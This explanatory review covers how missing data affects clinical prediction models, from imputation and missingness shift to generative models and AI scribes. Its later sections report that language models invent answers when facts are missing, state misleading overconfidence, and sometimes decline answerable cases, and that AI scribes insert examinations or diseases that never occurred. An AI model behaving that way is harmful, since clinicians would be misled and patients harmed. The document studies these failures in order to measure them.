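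Regression imputation, which fills in a single best estimate for each missing value, should never use the outcome, according to earlier research that Tsvetanova and colleagues cite. If it did in the example, it would fill in a high value for everyone who deteriorated and a normal value for everyone else, and the test would show a perfect AUROC of 1 among patients whose lactate nobody had measured.

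### What the simulation found

If the software will require every value, developers should build and test the model on complete data or use multiple imputation that includes the outcome. This worked when gaps arose by chance or depended on the recorded input, the outcome or both. It failed when gaps also depended on the missing value itself. If those gaps did not depend on the outcome, dropping patients with missing values still produced a good model, but no way of handling the gaps in the test data gave an accurate estimate of its performance.

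If the software will accept blanks, the safest choice is to handle them the same way in development, testing and use. This result is partly true by definition, because Tsvetanova and colleagues measured a test's error by comparing it with a test that handled gaps as they would be handled in use. It is more informative that few other combinations of methods gave results close to that benchmark. For example, many published studies test a model with multiple imputation and then use mean filling in practice, and this combination gave biased estimates of performance.

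The error in a test depended mainly on how the researchers filled gaps in the test data, and much less on how they had built the model. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore fill gaps the way its own software will, even if the developers did it differently.

Advice on whether to fit new imputation formulas to the test data depends on whether the model will accept missing values in use. Martin and colleagues advise against refitting for models that will accept them, because it biases the estimates. In use, a ward has one new patient at a time and has to rely on existing formulas. Tsvetanova and colleagues consider refitting useful for models that will require every value, especially if the reasons for gaps have changed since development.

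The Manchester team also used records of 6,600 patients who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018. The model predicted death within 90 days, which happened to 204 patients (3.1%). A lung function measurement was missing for 18% of patients, and creatinine and BMI were each missing for 9%. For a model that would use regression or multiple imputation in practice, testing with either method gave similar results, but testing with mean filling, pattern submodels or only the complete records gave quite different ones.

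Before the researchers received the data, the registry had removed every variable with more than 20% of its values missing, so the differences could be larger in ordinary hospital records. The researchers also had no complete version of the registry data and could not check the advice for software that requires every value.

For software that accepts blanks, they recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels, because a developer can publish the formulas and a hospital can apply them without the original data. They suggest that a calculator like QRISK3 should ideally have two models, one for patients with complete records and one for the rest.

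### The risk given the gaps

A model for incomplete records can aim at two different probabilities. With Y for the outcome, O for the patient's recorded values and M for the pattern of gaps, they are:

- P(Y | O), the risk given the recorded values
- P(Y | O, M), the risk given the recorded values and which values are missing

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) illustrates the difference with severe brain injury. Doctors ask trauma patients whether they take blood thinners, and a patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients answer and 45 of them have a severe brain injury, while 40 of the 100 who cannot answer have one. If doctors know nothing else about a patient who cannot answer, the probability of severe brain injury is 85 / 1,000 = 8.5% when the missing answer is ignored, P(Y | O). An emergency doctor would want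 the probability that takes the missing answer into account, P(Y | O, M), which is 40%.

The second probability is also easier to estimate. The development data contain everything it depends on, including the pattern of gaps, so a developer can estimate it whatever the reason for the gaps. The first probability may be impossible to estimate when gaps are MNAR. The two are equal when the pattern of gaps doesn't help predict the outcome once the recorded values are known.

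Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, almost any fixed rule for filling gaps leads to the best possible predictions, because the model can learn to correct for the filled values. This helps to explain why crude filling methods did well in some of the comparisons in the previous section. The choice of rule matters more with a small dataset or a simple weighted formula.

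### One model for each pattern of gaps

The pattern submodel estimates P(Y | O, M) directly. With two inputs there are four models: one for patients with both values, one for patients with only the first, one for patients with only the second, and one that gives the average risk to patients with neither. Developers fit each model only on patients with that pattern. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) writes the best possible predictor in this form:

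f(O, M) = sum over all patterns m of f_m(O) × 1[M = m]

The last term is 1 for the patient's own pattern and 0 for all others, so only one model contributes to the prediction.

In each submodel, the weights on the recorded inputs change to partly make up for the missing ones. Suppose the full formula is 2 × lactate + 1 × heart rate, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For patients without a lactate measurement, the best weight for heart rate is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) proves the general rule for normally distributed inputs. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) derives the best predictor for yes-or-no outcomes, assuming the inputs are normally distributed within each pattern of missing data. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020)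 shows that with other distributions, a submodel may need to be a curve even if the full model is a straight line.

Pattern submodels are a good choice when missing values will be allowed in use, few inputs have gaps and the development data are large. They need no assumption about why values are missing. But d inputs with gaps can produce 2^d patterns, so the number of people per pattern falls quickly as d grows. Hong and colleagues studied kidney disease in 77,175 people in London using 28 laboratory measurements, which allow about 268 million patterns. The records contained 9,505 of these patterns, with about eight people each on average, of whom about two developed the disease. Eight people are too few to fit a useful model, and a new patient whose pattern never occurred in development would get no prediction.

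One remedy is to let the submodels share most of their weights and differ only where the data support it. The existing version works only for weighted formulas.

### How many more patients a developer needs

Gaps increase the number of patients needed for any kind of model, but standard calculations of this number assume complete records. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, such a calculation gave a minimum of 897 patients for a model with ten inputs and an outcome that affected 20% of patients.

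The measure of reliability was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, usually because the model has learned chance patterns in a small dataset. With 897 complete records, 53% of the models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40–60% of patients had at least one gap, fewer than 40% of the models were in that range. With gaps in 60% of records, a model built with multiple imputation needed twice as many patients, 1,794, to be as reliable as one built on complete data.

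As a rough guide, a developer can divide the standard minimum sample size by the share of patients with complete records. If 40% of patients have a gap, a minimum of 897 rises to 897 / 0.6 = 1,495. If 60% have a gap, it rises to 2,243, which is more than the simulation required. Martin and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study instead whenever developers know enough about the likely gaps.

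### When the gaps change after development

Handling gaps the same way in development and in use does not protect a model if the gaps change. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift as a change in P(M | X), the chance of each pattern of gaps given the patient's values, while P(X, Y), the joint distribution of those values and the outcome, stays the same. Only the recording changes, so the relationship between health and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same too.

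A US healthcare provider's records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while official data put the true rate in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably got the vaccine at a pharmacy or a stadium. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate could suddenly double even if no patient's vaccination status had changed.

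A worked example shows what such a change does to a model. Suppose tomorrow's severity score equals today's measurement A, and a second measurement, B, has a correlation of 0.8 with A. All three are in standard deviations from their averages. B is always recorded. A is missing at random for 10% of patients in training and 60% in use, and the software fills the blanks with the average, 0. The best single formula for the training data is:

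severity = 0.85 × A + 0.19 × B

B gets little weight because A is nearly always there. In use, a patient with no A and a B of 2 gets a predicted severity of 0.38, but the best estimate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The model makes this kind of error six times as often as in training. The table gives the average squared error, which would be 1 for a model that always predicted the average:

| Model | A missing for 10% | A missing for 60% |
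|---|---|---|
| One formula, trained with 10% missing | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| One formula, retrained with 60% missing | n/a | 0.29 |
| A separate formula for each pattern | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The separate formulas are "severity = A" when A is recorded and "severity = 0.8 × B" when it is missing. Overall error rises because there is less information, but both formulas remain the best possible and need no retraining. An ordinary missing indicator would not help in this example because it adds the same amount for everyone without A, whereas the formula needs a larger weight for B.

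Zhou and colleagues prove this more generally. If the model's inputs show which values are missing, and the gaps are random or depend only on values that are always recorded, then P(Y | O, M) stays the same when the gaps change. If missing values look the same as real zeros, as with the vaccinations, the best weighted formula from training can do much worse than predicting the average, for example when two inputs partly cancel out. Suppose Y = 3A + B plus noise, and B = −3A plus noise, where A and both noise terms each have a standard deviation of 1. If A goes missing and is read as zero, the old formula has an average squared error of 10, compared with 2 for always predicting the average.

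The proof does not cover gaps that depend on a doctor's unrecorded judgement. In the earlier example of a hospital that halved its testing, untested patients became more likely to die. This changed P(Y | O, M), so a pattern submodel would also have been wrong.

Zhou and colleagues derived a correction for gaps that are random but invisible. It compares how often each input is non-zero before and after the change, so it needs no outcomes from the new setting. If recorded vaccinations double while the true rate stays the same, the new form must capture twice as many. In one simulation with two redundant inputs, the correction cut a weighted formula's error from 1.26 to 0.19 times the error of always predicting the average. Boosted trees reached 0.17 uncorrected, so a more flexible model can sometimes perform well without the correction.

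The correction made predictions worse on real data. The researchers predicted death within 48 hours at two US hospitals, training at one and testing at the other. With the correction, the AUROC fell from 0.593 to 0.540 in one direction and from 0.576 to 0.556 in the other. The hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their recording, and doctors do not skip tests at random.

### Newer methods and real changes

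In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) studied how testing differs between weekday and weekend admissions. In the Boston dataset MIMIC-III, intensive care patients who arrived at weekends and did well had fewer tests than similar patients who arrived on weekdays. Their neural network, DeepJoint, predicts survival, the time until the next test and which tests staff will do next. Learning all three tasks together is meant to stop the network from relying too heavily on one set of testing habits.

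In one study, researchers trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. They compared the versions by C-index, a form of the AUROC that also takes into account when patients died. The two versions differed by 0.011 on average for DeepJoint, and by the same amount for a simpler network that took the gaps and test times as inputs but did not predict them. The difference was 0.015 to 0.016 for networks that ignored whether and when staff tested. These figures all have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the ranking is uncertain. But the result counts against the common advice to make a model more portable by leaving out testing habits, because the models that left them out transferred no better.

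MissCVAE, a method by Hong and colleagues, does not impute missing values. One part of a neural network compresses the pattern of gaps into a few numbers, another does the same for the recorded values, and a survival model uses both. Similar patterns get similar numbers, so the model can handle patterns absent from its training data. In a simulated missingness shift, its error in predicted survival rose from 0.158 to 0.163, while the error of a model with missing indicators rose from 0.158 to 0.171. With regression imputation, the error barely changed, from 0.167 to 0.166.

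The researchers also trained models on patients in London and tested them in North East England. For kidney disease, MissCVAE had a C-index of 0.761, compared with 0.762 for both missing indicators and regression imputation, but it did better on a measure that also reflects the accuracy of the probabilities. For deaths from any cause, the C-index was 0.700 for MissCVAE and 0.706 for missing indicators. This test used a real change of region, but the patients differed as well as the gaps in their data, so only the simulation isolates the effect of missingness shift.

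A simpler method is to hide some values during training so that the model learns to make predictions despite gaps. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that predicts cancer survival from genetic data. For each patient in each round of training, they hid a random share of the values, up to half. They then tested the network on 102 US patients with lung cancer whose hospital had measured only 22 of the 197 genes in the training data.

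The network reached a C-index of 0.570 with values hidden during training and 0.555 without. A standard survival formula, with gaps filled by the mean, also reached 0.570. All three scores are close to 0.5, the score for guessing, and the researchers did not test comprehensively whether the differences were due to chance. The hospitals really did differ in which genes were missing, but training hid values at random, whereas a laboratory's gene panel leaves out the same genes every time. Hiding the blocks of genes that panels leave out might work better.

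### Averages across hospitals

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the stated certainty of its predictions. Each patient gets a prediction set, which contains the outcomes that the model's output does not rule out and may include death, survival or both. Developers choose a threshold so that the set contains the true outcome for a target share of patients, such as 90%. A single threshold can meet that target overall but miss it among patients without a certain test.

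In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for patients with and without one measurement, which they chose because hospitals differed most in how often they recorded it. They used intensive care data from 82 US hospitals and from six units of a Boston hospital, so the changes in recording were real. In each test, they measured how far the worse group was from the 90% coverage target. Separate thresholds reduced this distance in all six combinations of dataset and model, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. For a weighted formula in the 82-hospital data, it fell from 4.0 to 2.1 points, but grouping patients by predicted risk reduced it further, to 1.4 points.

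The benefit shrank when You and colleagues examined each hospital separately, and for boosted trees the separate thresholds did slightly worse than a single one. Pooling the hospitals' results had hidden errors in opposite directions. If the sets contain the true outcome for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is the 90% the developers promised, but neither hospital gets 90%. A hospital that wants to rely on such a figure has to calculate it from its own patients.

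## Generative models that read and write patient records

The models described so far calculate a risk from a fixed list of inputs. Generative models produce longer outputs, such as a sequence of future diagnoses, an answer to a doctor's question or a draft of a clinic note. Many can read a patient history or text of any length, so a missing fact leaves no empty field for a developer to fill. Some also write records that later models will use.

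### How Delphi-2M represents a life

Delphi-2M predicts how likely a person is to develop each of more than 1,000 diseases. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Like Foresight, it adapts the design of a chatbot's language model, but it is far smaller, with 2.2 million parameters.

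The model reads each person's medical history as a list of events with ages, for example asthma at 19, high blood pressure at 52 and a heart attack at 63. Each disease is listed only once, at its first diagnosis. There are 1,258 possible events: 1,256 diseases, death and "no event". Sex, BMI, smoking and drinking are inputs too, but the model does not predict them.

Many people go decades without a diagnosis, while their risk of disease rises with age. The researchers therefore inserted "no event" entries at random ages, one every five years on average, to break up the long intervals. Someone whose GP records never reached UK Biobank gets the same entries as someone who never fell ill, so the entries do not show that a person was healthy.

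From this list the model calculates a rate for every disease and for death. If λᵢ is the rate of event i, then:

- average time to the next event = 1 / (sum of all λ)
- chance that the next event is i = λᵢ / (sum of all λ)

Suppose only two events were possible, diabetes at a rate of 0.03 per year and death at 0.01. The next event would come after 25 years on average and would have a 75% chance of being diabetes. The software can draw an event and an age at random from these rates, add them to the history and repeat until it has simulated the rest of the patient's life.

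Among UK Biobank participants not used in training, the model's average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. For diabetes, the model did worse than a single long-term blood sugar test, which is not one of its inputs.

The researchers then ran the unchanged model on 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a test on later UK Biobank data. The Danish data had no GP records and no information on weight, smoking or drinking. Diagnoses came from a national register of hospital care and a register of deaths. A drop of 0.02 is small under those conditions, but AUROC does not measure whether the predicted rates were right for Danes.

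### Why a hospital diagnosis raises other predicted risks

UK Biobank assembled its diagnoses from questionnaires, GPs, hospitals, and cancer and death registers. Some of these sources were unavailable for some people or periods, so all the diagnoses they would have supplied are missing. The model's input doesn't label the source of each diagnosis, but the model can often infer it. A heart attack code, for example, usually comes from a hospital, so a person who has one probably has hospital data.

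Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Hospitals supplied 93% of the septicaemia (blood poisoning) diagnoses, and the model predicted a rate eight times higher for people with any other hospital data.

Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. The researchers accept this but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data. They do not estimate how much of the difference comes from sickness and how much from incomplete data.

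A simplified example shows how the artefact arises. Suppose 20,000 people each have a 1% risk of septicaemia. Hospitals have treated 40% of them for a hernia, which has no effect on that risk. The research file contains hospital records for only half of the people, so it shows 4,000 of the 8,000 hernias and 100 of the 200 cases of septicaemia:

| People in the file | Number | Septicaemia in the file | Risk the model learns | True risk |
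|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hernia code | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 1% |
| Without a hernia code | 16,000 | 60 | 0.375% | 1% |

In this file, a hernia now appears to make septicaemia 2.7 times as likely. The prediction happens to be correct for people with a hernia code, but it is too low for everyone else. A health service that knows the true average is 1% might double every prediction to match it, which is a common way to recalibrate a model. People with a hernia code would then get a predicted risk of 2%, twice the true figure, and everyone else would get 0.75%.

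Developers could reduce the error by including in the model's input which sources were available for each person at each age, so that it could distinguish "no hospital diagnosis" from "no hospital data". When training on periods without hospital data, they would also have to ignore diseases recorded mainly in hospitals, such as septicaemia, because these would rarely appear in the records.

Deaths are missing from UK Biobank for a different reason. The study recruited most people between the ages of 40 and 70, so it includes only those who lived long enough to join. The recorded death rate is therefore zero before recruitment and jumps afterwards. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated information that staff collected on the day people joined. The missing deaths also distort the rates of diseases that often kill, such as cancer.

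### Language models that answer without the facts

A language model, unlike a risk formula, can reply that information is missing. Researchers test whether it does so by removing facts and giving it the option to decline to answer.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In one version, the researchers replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers is correct." In another, they removed the clinical context and added an option stating that there was not enough information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 questions right in both the original set and a version with shuffled options. It chose a wrong answer to 18 questions when the right answer had been replaced and to 20 when the clinical context had been removed.

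The instructions said that one option covered missing answers or missing information. A patient's chart contains no such hint, so the error rate could be higher in practice. The researchers also tested free-text answers, which passed if they acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. How safe a model appeared depended partly on whether the grader was a human or another model from the same company.

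*ClinTraceBench* (2026) comes closer to a real chart. Its researchers turned patient records into dialogues covering several visits, then asked 1,500 questions about facts that the dialogues never stated. The only correct response was that the information was insufficient. The table shows how often four models gave an answer anyway:

| Model | Given the full history | Given the last visit only |
|---|---|---|
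| DeepSeek | 29.9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25.3% | 7.4% |

All four models invented answers more often when they were given more of the patient's record. A longer history probably contains more statements that look like an answer, such as a dose from an old prescription. But the models invented answers even more often when they had no patient information at all. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

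A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on that test and be useless to a doctor. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) therefore includes cases in which facts are missing but the decision is still clear. Suppose, for example, that a hospital offers blood thinners to patients with atrial fibrillation who have at least two points on the CHA2DS2-VASc score for stroke risk. A man of 76 gets two points for his age, so he qualifies even if his record has no information on diabetes. A man of 68 gets one point for his age, and diabetes would add another. If he has no other risk factors, his doctor needs to know whether he has diabetes before deciding.

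The models in *ClinDet-Bench* were almost always right when they had complete information. When the missing facts mattered, they often decided too early. They also tended to decline when the remaining facts were enough, though this was less pronounced. Different instructions could make the models decline more often, which helped when the missing facts mattered and hurt when they didn't. *ClinDet-Bench* concludes that the models were adjusting how often they declined overall, without reliably recognising which cases they could decide.

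A doctor may not be able to spot such errors from the model's stated confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of overconfidence when clinical facts are missing, compares stated confidence with confidence calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If a model assigns 0.30 to one option and 0.10 to each of three others, the calculated confidence is 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. A stated confidence of 90% would then be misleading, and the doctor would normally see only the 90%. The study also adds warnings of increasing strength to the questions, starting with a note that some details may be incomplete.

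Most of these tests present all the facts at once, whereas on a ward they arrive over hours. *ROUNDS* (2026) gives models a case in instalments and compares their diagnoses with and without permission to abstain. Models with permission may abstain if the facts do not narrow the diagnosis to one answer, but not merely because the case is hard.

Researchers who remove a fact from a record know that it was there, but a doctor cannot tell from a chart that never mentions diabetes whether the patient has it. A model output of "no history of diabetes" would count an unrecorded condition as absent, the same error that made patients with outside cardiologists look healthy.

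### MAI-DxO and cases with no gaps

Software can also collect missing information. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then requests more information and tests until it gives a diagnosis. The journal *Science* published a study of it on 22 October 2026. In the study, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians.

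Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted sequential diagnosis with exam questions that supply every relevant fact. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for errors. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

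In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO, which used the same model, generated a question about whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. The patient admitted it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

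In the simulation, a second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and answers the requests. In early trials, the gatekeeper often replied "Not Available" because the published case did not contain the requested details. Nori and colleagues found that this reply provided clues. A journal article tends to include the tests that mattered, so a missing result suggested that the test was irrelevant. This is another example of informative missingness, caused here by an author's choice of what to publish. The reply also discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry.

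The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result whenever the file had none, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

This is a sensible way to compare diagnostic reasoning because every reasonable request gets a realistic answer, but it removes the gaps in information that hospitals face. On a ward, a lactate result can take hours, an unconscious patient cannot answer questions, and another hospital may hold the key scan. Doctors often have to act before getting an answer. The gatekeeper also had the diagnosis, so its invented results fit it. Real data can mislead, as when a pulse oximeter reads too high or a record lacks the code for a known disease.

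Nori and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their cost estimates leave out waiting times, the risk and discomfort of tests, and whether a hospital can perform them. None of the cases involved a healthy patient, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. The *Science* study also compared it with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists.

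It is unknown how much gaps would lower the 83%. The 2025 results suggest that information matters a great deal. Language models working alone were right in 30–50% of cases if they ordered few tests and in 70–79% if they ordered many, although those that ordered more were also more capable. Researchers could measure the effect directly by having the gatekeeper withhold some results, such as those that a real laboratory would take more than four hours to return.

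Microsoft plans to study its MAI-DxO system at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose intensive care records make up MIMIC. The system will question patients in the emergency waiting room, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Patients may forget things, misunderstand a question or refuse to answer, so the study should show how well the system performs when a question gets no useful reply.

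### What AI scribes add and leave out

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Facts can be lost during transcription or drafting. *For the record*, a 2026 review, points out that the software can transcribe a word wrongly and that drafting requires a judgement about what to leave out. The review describes the evidence on AI-drafted notes outside dentistry as mixed: the notes tend to be thorough and well organised, but some omit or invent enough information to change a patient's treatment.

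The fairest comparison is with the notes doctors write themselves, which also have gaps. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. Each pair had one note by a clinician and one by a scribe, both from the same appointment:

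| Quality | Clinicians' notes | Scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough (out of 5) | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Organised (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Accurate (out of 5) | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Total (out of 40) | 34.6 | 37.06 |

The thoroughness score covers omissions, so the scribe appears to have left out less than the clinicians did. The difference in accuracy is three points across 18 notes, and one or two bad notes could account for it.

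AI scribes still omit things. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found at least one omission with each. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, cites other research in which omissions were the most common error. The group's doctors audited random notes and found that omissions and invented statements were infrequent. They may have missed some omissions, which are harder to spot than invented statements because the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice what is missing from the draft.

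According to *Beyond human ears*, studies that report low rates of invented statements find them in around 1–3% of cases. The figure depends on the definition, since some researchers count only factual errors and others include omissions and inconsistencies. The inventions can be serious, such as an examination that never took place or a disease the patient does not have.

Small audits are likely to miss rare but dangerous errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. They checked 356 of them for four kinds of error and rated the potential harm of each from 0 to 5. If one note in 1,000 had a dangerous omission, seven or eight of the 7,545 notes would have one, but there would be only a 30% chance that the 356 checked notes included any of them.

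AI scribes make some mistakes that a human would not. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe Dutch notes in which a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported having no fun. Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy after the patient had talked about their cancer history. At other times the scribe recorded drugs perfectly. Despite the errors, the cardiologists valued it because it cut documentation time by about 30% per visit and let them look at their patients.

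On this evidence, scribes probably fill gaps that arise when a doctor hears something but has no time to write it down, but they create new gaps when information is not spoken. *Beyond human ears* points out that audio-based software cannot capture body language or visible distress. A doctor who typed the note might have mentioned that a patient looked pale, but a doctor who relies on a scribe has to say so aloud or add it afterwards. A scribe also cannot record a family history of cancer if nobody asks about it.

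### How an omission becomes a missing input

Suppose a patient tells the doctor that they take pantoprazole, which they bought without a prescription. The fact could be lost as follows:

1. The scribe writes "plant care" in the draft.
2. The doctor deletes the odd phrase without remembering what the patient said, and signs the note.
3. Months later, a program searches the patient's notes for drugs and does not find pantoprazole.
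4. The program enters "no" in the model's field for that drug.
5. The model calculates the same risk as for a patient who does not take it.

Small losses at each step add up. If 1,000 patients mention a drug, the scribe might omit it for 60, and the doctors might restore it for 20 of those. The notes then contain 960 mentions. If the search program misses 5% of them, 912 reach the model, which treats the other 88 patients as not taking the drug.

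A scribe's omissions are most likely to affect inputs that depend on what patients say, including symptoms, smoking, family history and treatment elsewhere. Laboratory results and the hospital's own prescriptions are usually unaffected because they reach a model by other routes.

A more thorough scribe can also make an existing model less accurate. If the scribe records chest pain that doctors used to leave out, the model's predictions become too high for patients whose notes don't mention it, as in the stroke example with newly shared records. A clinic that introduces or updates a scribe could compare how often notes mention common symptoms before and after the change.

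Omissions and invented statements in the notes can both mislead language models that read them. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and a doctor later asks a chatbot about allergies, the safe reply is that the notes do not mention any. The *ClinTraceBench* results suggest that some models would give a definite answer instead. An invented statement is even harder to catch, because the chatbot can quote it accurately from a signed note.

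No published study appears to have traced an omission in a scribe's draft through to a later model's prediction. To do this, a hospital could keep the recordings of a few hundred consultations, with the patients' consent, and compare what people said with the signed note and with the values that reached the model. If it did the same for consultations where doctors wrote their own notes, it could also see whether the scribe had reduced the number of missing inputs.
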